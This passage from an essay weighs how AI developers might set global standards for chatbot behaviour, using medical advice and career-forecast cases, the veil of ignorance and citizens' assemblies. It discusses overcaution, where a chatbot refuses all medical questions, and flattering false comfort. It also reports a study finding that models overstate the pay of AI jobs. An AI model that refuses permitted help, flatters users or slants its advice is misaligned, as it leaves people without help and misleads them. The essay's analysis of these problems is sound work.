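That reply works well for accuracy and honesty, but less well for lawfulness. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that rules should apply predictably to everyone, and a harsh law can meet that standard as well as a fair one. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem and think the model should refuse to state falsehoods even when a law requires it to. A law that bans chatbots from giving medical advice is harder to fit into their scheme. Obeying it might protect Marit from a bad diagnosis but leave Akinyi with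 no medical advice at all.

In Kazeev and Phan's scheme, a refusal satisfies every limit, and its only drawback is that the model fails to help. If developers checked only the limits, a chatbot that refused all medical questions would pass. A floor that protects Akinyi therefore has to include a minimum of help, such as the danger signs of a serious illness and what to do until she can reach a clinic. OpenAI's policy contains a similar promise that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

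Kazeev and Phan also accept that models can't be perfectly honest in practice, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. They settle for models with more integrity than the surrounding society. If a developer set that standard country by country, people in the most corrupt countries would get the least honest models. Using one standard everywhere would avoid that.

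The floor would rule out giving Ana false comfort, even if it made her happier. Kazeev and Phan reject helpful lies as firmly as flattery, so the model couldn't exaggerate her prospects to keep her motivated. The model could still choose what to mention first and how gently to put it.

### Principles chosen without knowing one's country

A developer could decide what belongs in the floor by asking what people would accept if they didn't know which country they would live in. This applies the veil of ignorance, from the earlier discussion of alignment targets, to nationality. Nobody behind the veil could favour rich countries for their revenue or poor ones for their population.

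For medical advice, someone behind the veil would again want the model to refer her to a doctor where there is one and to give its best advice elsewhere. She would also want limits on how readily it recommends antibiotics, because she might turn out to be a stranger who later catches a resistant infection. In Ana's case, she might be Ana, Ana's employer or a shareholder in the AI company. A falsely optimistic answer could lead Ana to put off retraining for years, and a falsely pessimistic one could make her leave a good job. The person behind the veil would therefore want an accurate forecast, unless she was fairly sure of being the shareholder.

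In practice, though, the people imagining all this would probably work for the developer, and they might attribute their own opinions to everybody else. Gabriel thinks it may be premature to speak of worldwide agreement on principles for AI. The search for principles would first have to include many cultures, the principles would have to give concrete guidance, and people would have to keep endorsing them after seeing them in use. He also expects people behind the veil to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, so a rule for medical advice may not suit career advice.

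Researchers could partly test the idea by describing users only by their circumstances, such as distance from a doctor and money for medicine, and asking people in many countries to choose a rule before learning which user they would be. If Kenyans and Norwegians chose similar rules, the principle would have some empirical support. If they didn't, the developer would at least know that it was wrong to assume they would agree.

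A deeper objection draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as honesty and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes from this that there is no correct way to weigh such values for an AI system to learn. If so, developers can't use the veil to decide how blunt or gentle the model should be with Akinyi when her child may be dying. They can still use it to rule out options that almost nobody would accept, such as lying to her about the danger, and the model can ask her how much she wants to know.

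### Decisions by representative assemblies

A developer could bring some people together to decide, instead of imagining what people would agree to. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on selecting citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people chosen to resemble a whole population. People could also elect representatives, or pass their vote to someone they trust.

Unlike people answering a survey, members of an assembly learn from experts and from each other. They could hear how often the chatbot is wrong before deciding what it should do. Someone like Akinyi could explain to someone like Marit why "see a doctor" is useless advice in her village. A group that began split 64 to 36 might then agree almost unanimously on a rule that depends on whether a doctor is within reach. For Ana's question, an assembly could decide whether the model should offer comfort, suggest retraining, or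 mention that its maker has an interest in the answer.

Such meetings are possible across borders. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Keeping people involved can be difficult. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national deliberation on AI in which researchers surveyed 1,068 people at the start. Of the 570 who went on to the discussion and comparison groups, 271 completed the final survey. If the people who dropped out were busier or poorer than the rest, the final results would represent India less well than the first survey did.

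Reaching people who are offline is even harder. OpenAI funded several teams to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and most had serious difficulty recruiting offline participants. Visiting people at home, paying them to take part and providing interpreters would help, and would cost far less than training a leading model.

Organisers would still have to choose weights when allocating seats. In an assembly of 100, people from higher-income countries would get 16 seats if the weights were based on population and 80 if they were based on revenue. Choosing members at random would stop governments from appointing their own supporters, but people from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their government in front of others. Private ballots would reduce that problem.

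The most serious weakness is that companies have run these exercises as consultations, in which they choose the questions and can ignore the answers. Some discretion is reasonable, since an assembly might approve something dangerous or impossible to build. A company could keep that discretion and still let an independent body set the agenda, promise to adopt the assembly's decisions within stated limits, and publish its reasons whenever it rejected one.

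### When the developer has a stake in the answer

A company that sells AI can gain from what its chatbot tells Ana. If she believes that AI will improve her work, she is more likely to pay for it and less likely to vote for restrictions. The company may also gain from persuading her employer that AI can replace her. So it rarely has a commercial reason to prefer a neutral answer, though it won't always prefer a cheerful one.

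Models seem to favour AI when giving advice. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five recommendations on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest and what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually ranked first. This doesn't prove bias, because AI may have been a good recommendation, and questions about the "best" options "right now" tend to bring it up.

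Their salary test is more convincing. Changing only a job's title, to a closely matched one related to AI, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. In official American records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than the matched ones. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for similar jobs. If Ana asks a chatbot what to do when her job disappears, it may therefore steer her towards an AI career that pays less than the chatbot suggests.

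Nobody has shown that companies intended this. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed enthusiasm for AI from their training text, or learned that raters like ambitious advice. Rules against deliberate bias can fail to cover unintended bias. For example, OpenAI promises never to use system messages, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but that promise doesn't cover a slant the model picked up in training.

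Written principles can also favour whoever writes them. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany reads the constitution as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of users'. Shany also finds it unclear what sources the company uses to write more specific guidance, such as limits on medical advice.

The gap in optimism also lets companies choose a way of weighting opinion that supports what they already want. A developer that wanted its model to praise AI could weight opinion by population, cite online panels from hopeful countries, and present the result as listening to the Global South. One that wanted to avoid lawsuits over medical advice could weight opinion by revenue and present the result as caution. Online recruitment would help the first developer further, because the people who are cheapest to consult may also be the most likely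 to approve of the product. Some of the teams that OpenAI funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behaved.

Developers can publish their weights and voting rule before they collect any ratings, which makes it harder to choose weights that give the result they want. They can then report how the result would change under other weights. This would show the public whether the result depends on counting people, users or dollars equally and, if it does, whose preferences the company followed.

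Outsiders could check the tone directly by adapting the method of Trabelsi and colleagues. They would ask a model "Will AI take my job?" and then the same question about a competitor abroad, with equally strong evidence for each threat. If the model is consistently more reassuring about AI, the evidence can't explain the difference.
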